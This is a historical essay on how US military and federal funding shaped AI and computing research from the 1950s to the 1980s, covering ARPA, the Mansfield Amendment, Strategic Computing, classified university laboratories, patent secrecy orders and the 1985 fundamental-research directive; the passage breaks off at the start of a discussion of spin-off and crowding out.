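The first AI researchers worked with small sums from several sources. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, describes how a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who programmed a computer to prove theorems in logic, did much of that work at RAND with Air Force money. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky began with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. Jerome Wiesner's military-funded electronics laboratory provided these in return for help supervising graduate students. IBM also supported some early work, but around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against doing much more.

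ARPA changed the scale of this research. The government had founded the agency in 1958 to prevent more surprises like Sputnik. In 1962 its director, Jack Ruina, set up a computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, and hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run it. President Kennedy had asked for better command and control, the systems through which commanders follow events and give orders. Licklider thought the underlying problem was how people and computers could work together. Ruina, busy with missile defense, mostly left him alone.

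The office's budget grew from $9 million in 1962 to $23 million in 1970. MIT received $25 million of ARPA's money between 1963 and 1970 for Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to use one computer at once. In its early years the project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. McCarthy moved to Stanford and founded an AI laboratory there in 1963. Two years later ARPA increased Stanford's allocation, which paid for better computers and five large team projects. This made Stanford the third major center, after MIT and the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon University). Newell, who worked at Carnegie, wrote that nothing like ARPA's support had been "in our wildest imaginings".

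The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian agency for basic research, asked outside scientists to review the proposals it received, while ARPA's program managers relied on their own judgment. According to the National Research Council, a manager with a good idea had to persuade only the head of the office and the director of ARPA. Most of these managers were academics on leave for about two years, and each head of the computing office could choose his successor. Robert Taylor, who took over the office in 1966, did not remember funding any researcher working alone. He preferred teams because he thought individual researchers could find money elsewhere.

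The laboratories could work on problem solving, language, pattern recognition, theorem proving and much else, and their leaders felt no pressure to produce immediate applications. Contracts ran for several years, so graduate students could count on support until they finished their degrees. But ARPA concentrated its money on a few places. Students who trained at MIT or Stanford could rarely expect the same support for the same work at another university, and many took their skills into civilian computing instead.

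Licklider argued to the Defense Department that AI was a key to advanced command and control, and he justified Project MAC the same way. His own goal for the project was much broader, an advance "in the way of thinking about computing".

The researchers had few other sources of funding. In 1967 NSF's new computing office had $12.8 million, but $11.3 million of it went to computing facilities at universities, which left little for research on computing itself. The AI laboratories' freedom therefore depended on the views of a handful of people at ARPA. Licklider and his successors had strong ideas about where computing should go, and they funded work that fit those ideas. ARPA was still setting the agenda, though for reasons that had little to do with weapons.

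### The Mansfield Amendment

By 1969 the Vietnam War had made many people suspicious of the military's role in universities, and students were protesting defense research on campus. Eisenhower had warned that federal money might come to dominate scholars. Senator Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, wanted civilian agencies to fund research that had no clear military purpose. His amendment became section 203 of the defense authorization for fiscal 1970, which President Nixon signed that November. It barred the Defense Department from using the authorized money for any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

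The deputy defense secretary told the military services and defense agencies to review every active project and end those that failed the test. He required a written statement of each project's military purpose, but the department never defined "direct and apparent." Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office to find out what happened, and GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* gives the results for basic research.

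| Reviewer | Projects reviewed | Disqualified | Fiscal 1970 money involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | $3.9 million |
| ARPA and the Defense Atomic Support Agency | about 600 | 0 | none |

The services thus disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. Only 220 of these involved money from fiscal 1970, a total of $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of the department's $379 million for basic research. The immediate cut was $2.2 million in planned spending, because the other $6.6 million was for work that the department had already funded or was doing in its own laboratories. The long-term loss was larger, since most projects received their money in installments over several years, sometimes more than ten, and many of the disqualified ones would probably have gone on receiving it.

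The reviewers often disagreed about what the law required. In the Navy's general physics program, the scientific officers closest to the work rejected 5 of 200 projects, while their superiors rejected 47. A senior Air Force official reinstated 73 of 88 astronomy projects after deciding that a review team had been too strict. The Navy dropped a 14-year study of diet and tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Air Force gave up a study of migrating swans meant to help pilots avoid hitting them. Officials told GAO that "the proper phrases" could make nearly any project look relevant to a military mission.

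ARPA found wording to tie each of its projects to defense, so the AI laboratories lost no ARPA projects in the formal review. GAO had doubts about several projects, including a program of nearly $9.6 million at two universities to develop computer tools for behavioral scientists, which it thought NSF might be better suited to sponsor. ARPA's director told Congress that the agency had already reviewed its whole program in late 1967 and early 1968 and steered it toward defense. He said the amendment mainly made ARPA put the military purpose of each project in writing.

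The amount of research that moved to NSF is hard to measure. The foundation's budget request for fiscal 1971 included an increase so that it could support good projects that the Defense Department and other agencies had dropped. But the request did not guarantee any project a grant, since Congress still had to appropriate the money and NSF had to find the work good enough. According to the National Research Council, several of the Defense Department's basic research programs in computer science did move to NSF. The $8.8 million is a poor guide to the total because some of the disqualified projects ended, and the department shifted other work to NSF later, as its priorities changed.

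The strict test lasted only a year. In October 1970 Congress changed it to require only that research have, in the opinion of the defense secretary, "a potential relationship to a military function or operation". *Public Law 91-441* (1970) applied the same words to research that contractors chose for themselves and charged to the government as overhead. A program manager no longer had to name a specific function or show a direct connection, so almost any work on computers could qualify.

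### Caution among program managers

Some program managers thought they could satisfy Congress by rewriting their project descriptions, and the National Research Council says they were no doubt often right. But it concludes that the amendment, and the mood behind it, led the government to expect results sooner. The computing office's budget partly supports this conclusion. The Defense Department separates basic research from "exploratory development", which is closer to practical use. At first the office classed all its computer research as basic. By the early 1970s, more than half of its budget was for exploratory development, which also accounted for most of the budget's growth after 1971.

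Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon lost little of their AI money in this period, but they had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results, and many of their researchers felt constrained. When Licklider returned to run the office in 1974, he found that it had changed.

The Mansfield Amendment was only partly responsible. ARPA had begun steering its projects toward defense two years before it passed, and the cost of the war was squeezing the Pentagon's research budget. Lawrence Roberts, who took over the computing office in 1969, gave AI its own line in the budget, which made it easier for officials and members of Congress to ask what they were getting for the money. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a skeptical report on AI for the British government, and the Defense Department set up a panel that raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money out of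 robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had built a mobile robot called Shakey. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran DARPA's computing office, denied that Lighthill's report had any effect in the United States.

The amendment probably mattered most because it made approving projects riskier for managers. A manager who could fund a vague but interesting idea with little to fear in 1965 might, after 1969, have to defend it in writing to someone who had never heard of it. George Heilmeier, who came from industry and was DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, pressed his managers harder for useful applications. One of them recalled "tremendous pressure to produce stuff that looked like it had a short applications horizon". The remark doesn't establish how much the work itself changed, but a laboratory that had promised a result soon would at least have to show something.

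### The speech program

Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research program in 1971 to build a computer that could understand continuous speech. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it, and the committee's chairman, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, thought the goal impossible. Roberts wanted a system with a 10,000-word vocabulary that could understand anyone. His own advisers, including Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. The narrower goals therefore came partly from the scientists, who wanted to keep the sponsor from promising too much.

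ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to continue for another five if the work went well. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, System Development Corporation and Bolt, Beranek and Newman. According to the National Research Council, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to meeting the original goals in 1976 and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled at the start how to test the systems, and the researchers and DARPA's managers disagreed about what the results meant. Some managers thought the program had failed. DARPA ended it without paying for the second five years.

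Licklider believed that the program had met its main objectives but ended anyway because it had not produced a conspicuously good device. Mark Stefik, an AI researcher, saw the episode as a warning against imposing short-term goals on an undeveloped field. DARPA may still have been right to stop, since even HARPY was far from a system that an officer could use. But a sponsor that sets a five-year target, then stops funding the work when the laboratories have arguably reached it, gives them little reason to trust the next target.

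Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had a different objection, which relaxing the program's goals would not have addressed. He asked why the military wanted machines that could understand speech and warned that such machines would make it much easier for governments to monitor telephone calls.

Its most useful result came from an approach that most of the researchers did not favor. At Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker calculated how likely certain words were to follow one another, ignoring grammar and meaning. They used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each with its own probability of producing a given sound. Mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that works for the Defense Department, had helped develop the theory. The Bakers moved to IBM, which kept working on speech after DARPA stopped, and in 1982 they founded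 Dragon Systems. In 1997 the company released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984, and this time it agreed with the researchers beforehand on how to measure success. It tested every group on the same material each year, and the tests drew in companies and foreign universities that had no DARPA contract. The groups quickly copied whatever worked best, which got good techniques into products sooner but may also have discouraged people from trying methods as unusual as the Bakers' had once been.

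### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office from 1979 to 1985, wanted to restore the basic research funding that the office had lost in the 1970s. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the program that resulted, says he conceived it "as a source of patronage for his professional family". Kahn imagined the work as a pyramid, in which better chip-making facilities would lead to better microelectronics, then to faster computers, and finally to AI software that could see, hear and reason.

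Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to win Congress's support for the plan. He connected it with President Reagan's military buildup and with the fear that Japan, which had begun an ambitious computer program, would overtake American industry. He also wanted military applications that people could picture, and he asked Clinton Kelly, an engineer who had worked on robotics at DARPA, to outline them. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that the applications had both to use the technology Kahn expected to have and to interest the armed services. DARPA announced the program in 1983, and by 1993 it had spent an extra $1 billion on computer research.

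The autonomous land vehicle was meant to drive itself along roads and across open country for the Army. Martin Marietta built a test vehicle with video cameras and a laser scanner. It followed a road near Denver and later crossed some rough ground, but it moved slowly, and shadows could interfere with its navigation. DARPA dropped the vehicle in the late 1980s, but Carnegie Mellon continued similar research with a converted van.

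The pilot's associate was meant to advise an Air Force fighter pilot by watching for threats, checking the aircraft's condition and suggesting what to do next. Contractors demonstrated versions of it in simulators, but the Air Force did not put it into its fighters.

Battle management was meant to help Navy commanders follow the state of their forces and compare possible plans. It came closest to everyday use. The Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii tried several of its programs, including one that tracked which ships were ready and suggested replacements for those that were not.

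Roland and Shiman conclude that the program produced some remarkable technology but never the machine intelligence it had promised, because the parts did not fit together as Kahn had planned. The National Research Council blames both the AI, which often did not work well enough, and the difficulty of fitting it into larger systems. Contractors missed milestones that DARPA had widely publicized. Some of the companies that had grown up around the program also lost business, because cheaper general-purpose workstations could soon do the work of the expensive AI computers they sold.

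These failures made AI an easy target for cuts when money was short. Pressure to reduce the federal deficit had already led to cuts in the program in the mid-1980s. Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. He doubted that expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, were much of an advance, and he cut their funding. DARPA's managers kept the parts of the program that had done well, mainly the fast computers, and renamed the effort "high performance computing". The goal changed from machine intelligence to solving scientific problems such as weather modeling.

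### Military direction or military language

Military money may have gradually turned AI toward military ends, or researchers may have learned to describe the work they already wanted to do in terms that would persuade the Defense Department and Congress to fund it. Federal AI spending figures, which the National Research Council takes from a 1992 study, give some support to both readings.

| Federal AI research ($ million) | 1984 | 1988 |
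|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44 | 86 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 13 | 73 |
| Strategic Computing, all classed as applied | 49 | 115 |
| Total | 106 | 274 |

Applied research grew much faster than basic research, which fits the first reading. About 60 percent of Strategic Computing's money also went to industry, while ARPA's AI money in the 1960s had gone mostly to a few universities. More than 20 of Strategic Computing's 30 prime contractors for software and AI were established defense firms. But funding for basic research nearly doubled, so the applied work did not displace it. Some of the shift toward applied research also came from how the work was labeled, because DARPA budgeted all of Strategic Computing as applied research even though its goals required basic advances.

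The second reading is clearly better for the 1960s. Licklider talked to the military about command and control but funded time-sharing and theorem proving. The people who approved projects had often come from the laboratories and expected to return, so the researchers hardly had a separate sponsor to fool.

It fits the later period less well. A laboratory could write a sentence about military relevance with almost no effort, but a promised demonstration took up engineers, money and time. Once DARPA had told the Army that a vehicle would drive itself by a certain date, somebody had to work on that vehicle instead of a more interesting problem. Kahn may have wanted only patronage, but Cooper had obtained the money by promising applications, and the program's managers had to try to deliver them. The researchers thus had to shape part of their work around the language they had used to win support.

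Both histories have weaknesses on this point. The National Research Council relied partly on interviews with the leaders of AI centers, who had benefited from DARPA and had reason to remember its early years fondly. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, notes that they focus more on individuals than on institutions, which may make personal motives such as Kahn's look more important than they were. Roland and Shiman were at least not writing to please DARPA. The agency commissioned their book, but Roland finished it without DARPA's money after a new manager tried to cancel it on the grounds that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavorable one would help the agency's critics.

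The military did get something for its investment. In 1990 and 1991 it used DART, a planning program supported by DARPA, to plan the movement of troops and supplies to the Persian Gulf. A former DARPA director claimed that DART alone had justified everything the agency had ever spent on AI. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and scheduling transport fell far short of the intelligent machines in Kahn's pyramid.

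Some computer scientists worried more about how the military would use their research than about how DARPA was affecting it. Severo Ornstein, who had worked with Kahn on the winning bid to build the agency's computer network, the ARPANET, helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which opposed Strategic Computing. Its members argued that nobody could test a battle management system under real war conditions, and that commanders might rely on it anyway. That objection holds even if the applications began as a way to raise money, because DARPA had promised the armed services usable systems.

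## Classified research and the universities that gave it up

The academic AI laboratories could publish most of what they did for DARPA, but much other defense research was secret. A laboratory that accepts classified work lets the government decide who may do it, where, and who may read the results. Around 1970 several universities gave up laboratories that did such work, partly because of the secrecy and partly because of the weapons, but the laboratories kept their military customers.

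### How classified work is organized

Information becomes classified when an authorized official decides that releasing it would damage national security. Since 1953 the government has used three main levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how serious the damage would be. A separate law makes data on nuclear weapons secret as soon as someone produces it.

A company or university needs a facility clearance before it can receive classified material, and an agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The government checks the organization for foreign ownership or influence, and its senior managers need clearances too. Each researcher then needs a personnel clearance, which requires a background investigation that can take months. Foreign citizens generally cannot get one, which rules out many graduate students.

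A clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets, but they may see a particular one only if they have a "need to know", meaning they need the information for an assigned task. Two engineers with the same clearance may therefore be unable to discuss their work with each other. They work in guarded rooms and, today, on networks not connected to the public internet. If they want to publish even an unclassified part of their work, they usually have to submit the paper for government review first.

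The most sensitive work goes into special access programs, each with its own list of approved people. The defense secretary normally reports on them to the congressional defense committees. For a few programs, he can waive most of the reporting and tell only the committees' chairs and senior minority members, so most members of Congress vote on a budget that includes programs they have never heard of.

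The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* lists several costs of classification: the salaries of the people who classify and declassify documents, clearance investigations, and the extra expense of making hardware in secure areas. It also includes losses from wrong decisions by officials who never saw the relevant secrets, though these are probably impossible to estimate.

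### A separate scientific community

Scientists who did secret work could still have colleagues and readers. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes how the national laboratories developed a "classified community" with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. Westwick sees the scientists' acceptance of secrecy as a pragmatic and patriotic adjustment to the Cold War. They also had some say in its limits. In an article for other physicists, also titled *Secret science*, Manley (1950) explained that scientists in the atomic energy program themselves judged conflicts between security and open publication.

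This community may have been very large. The historian Galison argues in *Removing Knowledge*, an essay on classification, that the classified literature is at least as big as the open literature in the Library of Congress, though he admits nobody knows how many secret documents exist.

Other cleared specialists can find mistakes in a secret journal, but an outsider with a useful idea from another field will never read it. Researchers who publish there also get no public credit. The website of the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, has an account of interviews with weapons scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia. Many said that classified projects had cut them off from mainstream research, and some said that academic scientists refused to send them drafts of new articles. Most regretted that their secret work did nothing to advance their disciplines. The group has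 an interest in making weapons work look bad, but the complaint is plausible, since scientists have little reason to share drafts with a colleague who can't share any in return.

### The transistor stays open

Bell Labs kept the transistor out of classified research by giving the armed services only a week's notice before announcing it in June 1948. The services considered classifying it but let the announcement go ahead.

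They remained uneasy about letting others learn how to make transistors. In September 1951 Bell held a meeting for about 300 engineers, many of them from the services and defense contractors, and explained what transistors could do but said very little about how to make them. In April 1952 it taught the manufacturing methods to about 40 companies, including Texas Instruments and several foreign firms, that had each paid $25,000 as an advance on royalties.

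If the military had classified the transistor, it could still have bought transistors from Bell and a few cleared suppliers. But companies without a clearance could hardly have improved the device, and the military would have lost much of the later competition among chipmakers. Bell had its own reasons to be open, since it wanted royalties and was facing the antitrust suit that ended in the patent decree of 1956.

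### What wartime secrecy orders did to inventors

The Second World War provides thousands of smaller cases that suggest what might have happened if the transistor had been kept secret in the 1950s. From July 1940 the Patent Office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret, and it then stopped examining their applications. Inventors could not appeal, and those who disclosed their inventions risked up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the office issued about 11,200 of these orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. They covered cryptography and radar but also synthetic rubber and fuel production, which had obvious civilian uses.

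The government chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so comparing them directly with open ones would be misleading. Gross instead used differences in how long inventions stayed secret. Nearly all the remaining secrecy orders expired together on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 might have been secret for years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. He compared each group with other patents of the same year and technical class, and looked at whether later patents cited them.

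Among companies and inventors outside the government's wartime research program, the secret patents filed in 1945 were almost 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Most of the difference came from citing patents filed three or four years after the original. Inventors thus seem to have lost several years of follow-on work, though they did not forget the inventions permanently.

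Secrecy also changed what affected firms worked on. Gross measured what share of each firm's wartime patent applications in a field were placed under secrecy orders, and whether the firm still patented in that field after the war. He estimated that a firm with all its applications in a field under secrecy orders was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50, relative to its prewar record, than a firm with almost none. For firms with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the difference was 67 points. The effect lasted until at least 1960, although most of the orders had ended in 1945.

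Some products also reached customers late. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for technical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared there in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

He found that secrecy had no clear effect on companies that did research for the government during the war. They could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers, and the government could buy it from them. Secrecy therefore did the most harm to firms that had no government business.

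Gross can't rule out that firms that stopped patenting kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets. He thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. He also can't say whether the country invented less overall, since the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war. The orders did protect secrets, since new technical words from the secret patents became more common in books only from 1945. Secrecy may also affect a defense laboratory differently, because the government has already paid for the research and may be the only possible buyer.

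### Lockheed's Skunk Works and the Navy's A-12

Secrecy can also speed up a project. Lockheed's Skunk Works, a closed group that the engineer Clarence "Kelly" Johnson set up in 1943, built its first jet fighter in 143 days. In the 1950s it flew the U-2 spy plane about eight months after the government approved the project. Johnson wanted few reports, strict limits on visitors, and only 10 to 25 percent of the people a normal program would use. Security rules helped him keep out officials who would have asked for changes or more paperwork.

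Secrecy probably contributed less to this speed than small teams, simple approvals and a customer who trusted Johnson. A company could have all three in an open program, though it might find it harder to turn outsiders away. The Skunk Works also sometimes missed its deadlines. Its A-12, a faster spy plane for the Central Intelligence Agency, first flew in April 1962, about a year late and well over its original price.

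The Navy's A-12, a different aircraft, shows the risk more clearly. In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop a carrier-based attack aircraft that would be hard to detect by radar. The contract had a ceiling price of about $4.8 billion, and the aircraft was a special access program. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was going well. About five weeks later the companies told the Navy that they would miss the date for the first flight and exceed the ceiling price. The aircraft was also thousands of pounds too heavy. The Navy canceled the program on 7 January 1991, after spending about $2.7 billion without receiving any aircraft.

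Special access rules had limited how many auditors, cost analysts and members of Congress could look at the A-12 program. But some analysts with access had forecast a large overrun, and a Navy inquiry found that managers had passed on more optimistic estimates. Officials had also restricted bad news about Lockheed's C-5A, an unclassified aircraft. Secrecy made the A-12's troubles easier to hide, but the fixed price for an untried design did more to cause them.

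Secrecy may also have caused some of the technical trouble. The two companies said they needed stealth technology from other secret programs to build the aircraft, and that the government had refused to share it. Courts could not examine this claim without exposing military secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that neither side could use the courts to recover money from the other over a dispute that secrecy prevented the courts from settling. In 2014, after 23 years of litigation, General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, ended the case by giving the Navy aircraft and credits worth about $400 million. People outside the secret programs still could not tell whether the companies' claim was true.

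### MIT and the Instrumentation Laboratory

Universities found these rules harder to accept than companies did, because they expected their researchers to publish and teach. MIT had two large laboratories that did secret work. Lincoln Laboratory, in the suburb of Lexington, developed radar and other electronics. The Instrumentation Laboratory, in buildings around the campus, designed guidance systems for missiles and for the Apollo spacecraft. Charles Stark Draper, a professor of aeronautics, had founded it in the 1930s.

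MIT's *Report of the President for the Academic Year 1970-1971* (1972) shows that they spent about $105 million that year, compared with about $62 million for all the research on campus. They also brought secrecy into the university's teaching. Howard Johnson, MIT's president, later recalled his surprise on learning that some student theses were classified.

On 4 March 1969 students and faculty stopped their research for a day to protest against military work. *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), the laboratory's own anniversary history, says the protesters soon focused on the guidance system for Poseidon, a submarine missile that would carry several independently aimed warheads. They feared it would speed up the arms race. In April they planned a march on the laboratory, but Draper met them and invited a group to lunch, and the march became an open-air discussion.

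On 21 April Johnson refused their demand for a moratorium on weapons research and appointed a panel of students, faculty and laboratory staff, led by William Pounds, the dean of MIT's management school. Many of the activists wanted MIT to keep the laboratories and turn them to peaceful work, since a separate laboratory could ignore the university's objections.

The panel agreed with much of this. It assumed that the laboratories would stay at MIT and recommended a better balance of military and civilian research, fewer classification barriers and a standing committee to review new projects. According to Time's *Universities*, every panel member thought Poseidon had moved too far beyond basic research to suit a university laboratory, but they disagreed about aircraft that could take off vertically. Most of the panel defended this work because such aircraft might one day carry passengers between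 cities, while the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that governments would use them mainly to put down insurgencies.

That October the executive committee of MIT's governing board decided that MIT would take on no new work on systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons", but could continue to advance technology with defense applications. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that Johnson had announced MIT would not renew the contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance. He also said that MIT might have to cut its ties with the laboratories if it could not find enough money for civilian work.

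Draper objected. In The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969), he said he had nothing against a laboratory for urban problems, but asked "why tear down what we've already built up?" He also expected some researchers to leave MIT because civilian projects lacked funding. The Crimson called his departure a retirement, but he told the New York Times that he had been fired. MIT later brought him back as president of the laboratory, which it had renamed after him.

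Johnson allowed a year to test the new rule. In November 1969 protesters tried to block the laboratory's entrances, and the police cleared the streets. Meanwhile the new standing committee, which some called the "Morals Committee", delayed the laboratory's proposal to design the guidance for Trident, Poseidon's successor, because it doubted that the work complied with the rule.

In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would keep Lincoln and give up the Draper Laboratory. The October rule was narrower than the ban on military research at the Draper Laboratory described in the Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*. It restricted work according to how close the work was to a finished weapon. Lincoln generally developed technology at an earlier stage, so it could continue to work almost entirely for the military. Lincoln's greater distance from the demonstrations probably also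 helped.

Both Lincoln and Draper had connections with teaching, so those connections do not explain MIT's choice between them. In 1970–71 some 349 students had what MIT called significant educational contact with the Draper Laboratory, and 11 completed graduate theses there. MIT wanted Draper's connections with teaching to continue after the separation.

### Three years to separate

The Draper Laboratory became a separate division of MIT in June 1970, with its own board. The board wanted a future for the laboratory that its staff and sponsors would accept, and terms that would protect MIT from "a potentially critical financial impact". Draper's contracts helped pay MIT's indirect costs, so losing them suddenly could have hurt the whole university.

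The board considered selling the laboratory to its employees or to a large defense contractor, but chose to make it an independent nonprofit corporation. Nearly all the laboratory's value lay in its staff, and its military sponsors trusted its advice on buying equipment partly because it made no profit. John Foster, the Defense Department's research director, helped arrange the transfer of its contracts to the new corporation and later joined the corporation's board. Robert Duffy, an Air Force general who had managed missile guidance programs, became president when the laboratory left MIT on 1 July 1973.

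The laboratory tried some civilian work during these years. It helped automate clinical chemistry, worked on ocean sensors and signed a contract with the carmaker Fiat to study industrial controls. But the medical work occupied only about four senior staff members full-time, in a laboratory of 1,714 people, which bore out Johnson's doubts about civilian money.

Military work soon made up more of the laboratory's business than it had before the protests. In 1969 NASA had provided more than half of its work. In 1971, when the laboratory was still formally part of MIT, the Navy gave it responsibility for Trident's guidance. It went on to design guidance for the Air Force's MX missile and for Trident II. Wiltshire reported in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, an article in the Harvard student newspaper, that nuclear guidance systems dominated the laboratory's priorities and that protesters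 picketed it every week. The shift was probably due mainly to the end of Apollo, since the laboratory would have needed new contracts under any owner. But as an independent corporation it no longer had a university committee that could delay a proposal. In 1983 Cambridge voters rejected a proposal to make the city nuclear-free, 60 percent to 40.

### Other universities that gave up laboratories

At least four other universities separated themselves from large defense laboratories in these years.

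| University | Laboratory | Year of separation | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | Electronics Research Laboratories | 1967 | Riverside Research Institute, a nonprofit |
| Stanford | Stanford Research Institute | 1970 | Independent nonprofit, now SRI International |
| Cornell | Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory | 1972 | Calspan, a company run for profit |
| Michigan | Willow Run Laboratories | 1973 | Environmental Research Institute of Michigan, a nonprofit |

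Columbia was the first of these universities to give up classified research, a year before students occupied its buildings. Its electronics laboratory worked on military radar and missile defense, and much of the work was classified, so the laboratory fit awkwardly within a university. Protests were growing by then, but they explain Columbia's decision less well than they explain the later ones.

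Stanford's case resembles MIT's. In April 1969 students occupied a campus electronics laboratory for nine days, demanding an end to secret and war-related research. Many also wanted Stanford to take closer control of the Stanford Research Institute and change its work. Stanford ended classified research on campus, but its trustees separated the institute from the university, giving up the control the students had wanted them to use. The Defense Department remained one of the institute's most important sponsors.

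Cornell's teaching depended less on its laboratory, because the laboratory was in Buffalo, about 150 miles from the main campus. The laboratory had studied counterinsurgency in Thailand for the Defense Department, which angered opponents of the Vietnam War. Cornell also hoped to make money from a sale, and in 1968 it agreed to sell the laboratory to a computer company for $25 million. A lawsuit delayed the sale until the buyer could no longer pay. The laboratory then became Calspan, which continued to test aircraft and do other military research.

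Willow Run had developed radar and infrared sensors for the Army, some of them useful for finding people and vehicles at night. After several years of protest and faculty debate over classified research, the University of Michigan transferred the laboratory to a new nonprofit, the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan. The name was accurate because the same sensors could survey crops and forests from the air, but the institute kept working for the military. Much of its business and part of Calspan's later passed to Veridian, a defense company that General Dynamics bought in 2003.

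### A more open campus and the same military work

Divestment made research on campus a good deal more open. Students were less likely to write theses their friends could not read, and professors no longer needed a clearance to see what a neighboring laboratory was doing. Many universities still took Defense Department money for work they were free to publish.

Protesters who had hoped to stop a weapon achieved much less. Sponsors moved their contracts to the new organizations, and the engineers usually stayed with the projects. The protesters might have had more influence if the universities had kept the laboratories and someone had paid for civilian work. Without that money, the sponsors could have hired the same engineers elsewhere, as the Army had done in 1961 after its dispute with Johns Hopkins.

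The universities could give up classified research because they had tuition, gifts and other research to live on. MIT's two laboratories did well over half of its research by value, but that share overstates MIT's dependence on defense contracts, which paid mainly for people and equipment inside those laboratories. MIT could lose Draper and still be a university, but a contractor like Lockheed could hardly have given up weapons without becoming a different company.

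MIT also never gave up secret research altogether. Its Lincoln Laboratory had 4,500 staff and a budget of about $1 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *MIT Lincoln Laboratory*. The Draper Laboratory also survived on its own. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Draper Lab, Massachusetts* puts its staff at about 1,400, down from as many as 2,000 in the 1960s.

### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

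By the early 1980s universities also faced attempts to restrict unclassified research, because officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American technology from journals and conferences. In August 1982 the Defense Department objected that papers at an engineering conference in San Diego might break export laws, and researchers withdrew about 100 of them. Some researchers had little time to find out what the department objected to in their papers.

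A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, examined the danger that year. It found that the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of American technology, but that very little of the damage came from open university research, and it recommended leaving most of that research unrestricted. Most of the panel's members came from universities and industry, which stood to benefit from this conclusion, but they had also seen secret intelligence on the subject.

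President Reagan largely adopted its approach on 21 September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. It states that these results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If an agency thinks national security requires control, it should classify the work rather than leave it unclassified and tell the researchers whom they may talk to. A university can therefore know before it signs a contract whether it is accepting secret research.

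The directive still sets the basic policy. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed it in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and in 2008 and 2010 the Defense Department told its officials to follow it. But the directive allows exceptions where a statute requires them, including the export laws. Agencies have also created a large category of "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but must still be protected. If a contract requires a university to protect such information or get approval before publishing, the work may no longer count as fundamental research. The definition of fundamental research also excludes proprietary research, so the directive does not cover results that a company keeps secret for commercial reasons.

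## Whether defense spending helped or displaced civilian innovation

The 1985 directive protected open research at universities, but at the height of the Cold War companies did most of the research and development (R&D) the government paid for, and much of it was secret. Civilian industry could still gain from this work through spin-off, the civilian use of technology the military had first paid for. It could also lose through crowding out, when defense work took engineers or money away from civilian research. Economists have found evidence of both but disagree about which was larger.

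### Telling the two apart

Spin-off works through knowledge, people and equipment. A company may apply what it learned on a military product to a commercial one, as IBM did with magnetic-core memory. An engineer who trained on a missile contract may take a civilian job, and a laboratory may use a wind tunnel or computer from a military project for commercial work.

Defense spending can crowd out civilian innovation when both need the same scarce people or money. Physicists take years to train, so a military service that suddenly needs more of them has to bid for those who already exist. Civilian laboratories then lose some of their staff or pay more to keep them. Money can also be scarce, if a company invests in a defense plant instead of a new consumer product. A company may also let the government pay for research it would otherwise have funded itself.

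Both can happen in the same industry at once, so economists often estimate the net effect as an elasticity. Here it is the percentage change in companies' own research spending, P, divided by the percentage change in the government's, G:

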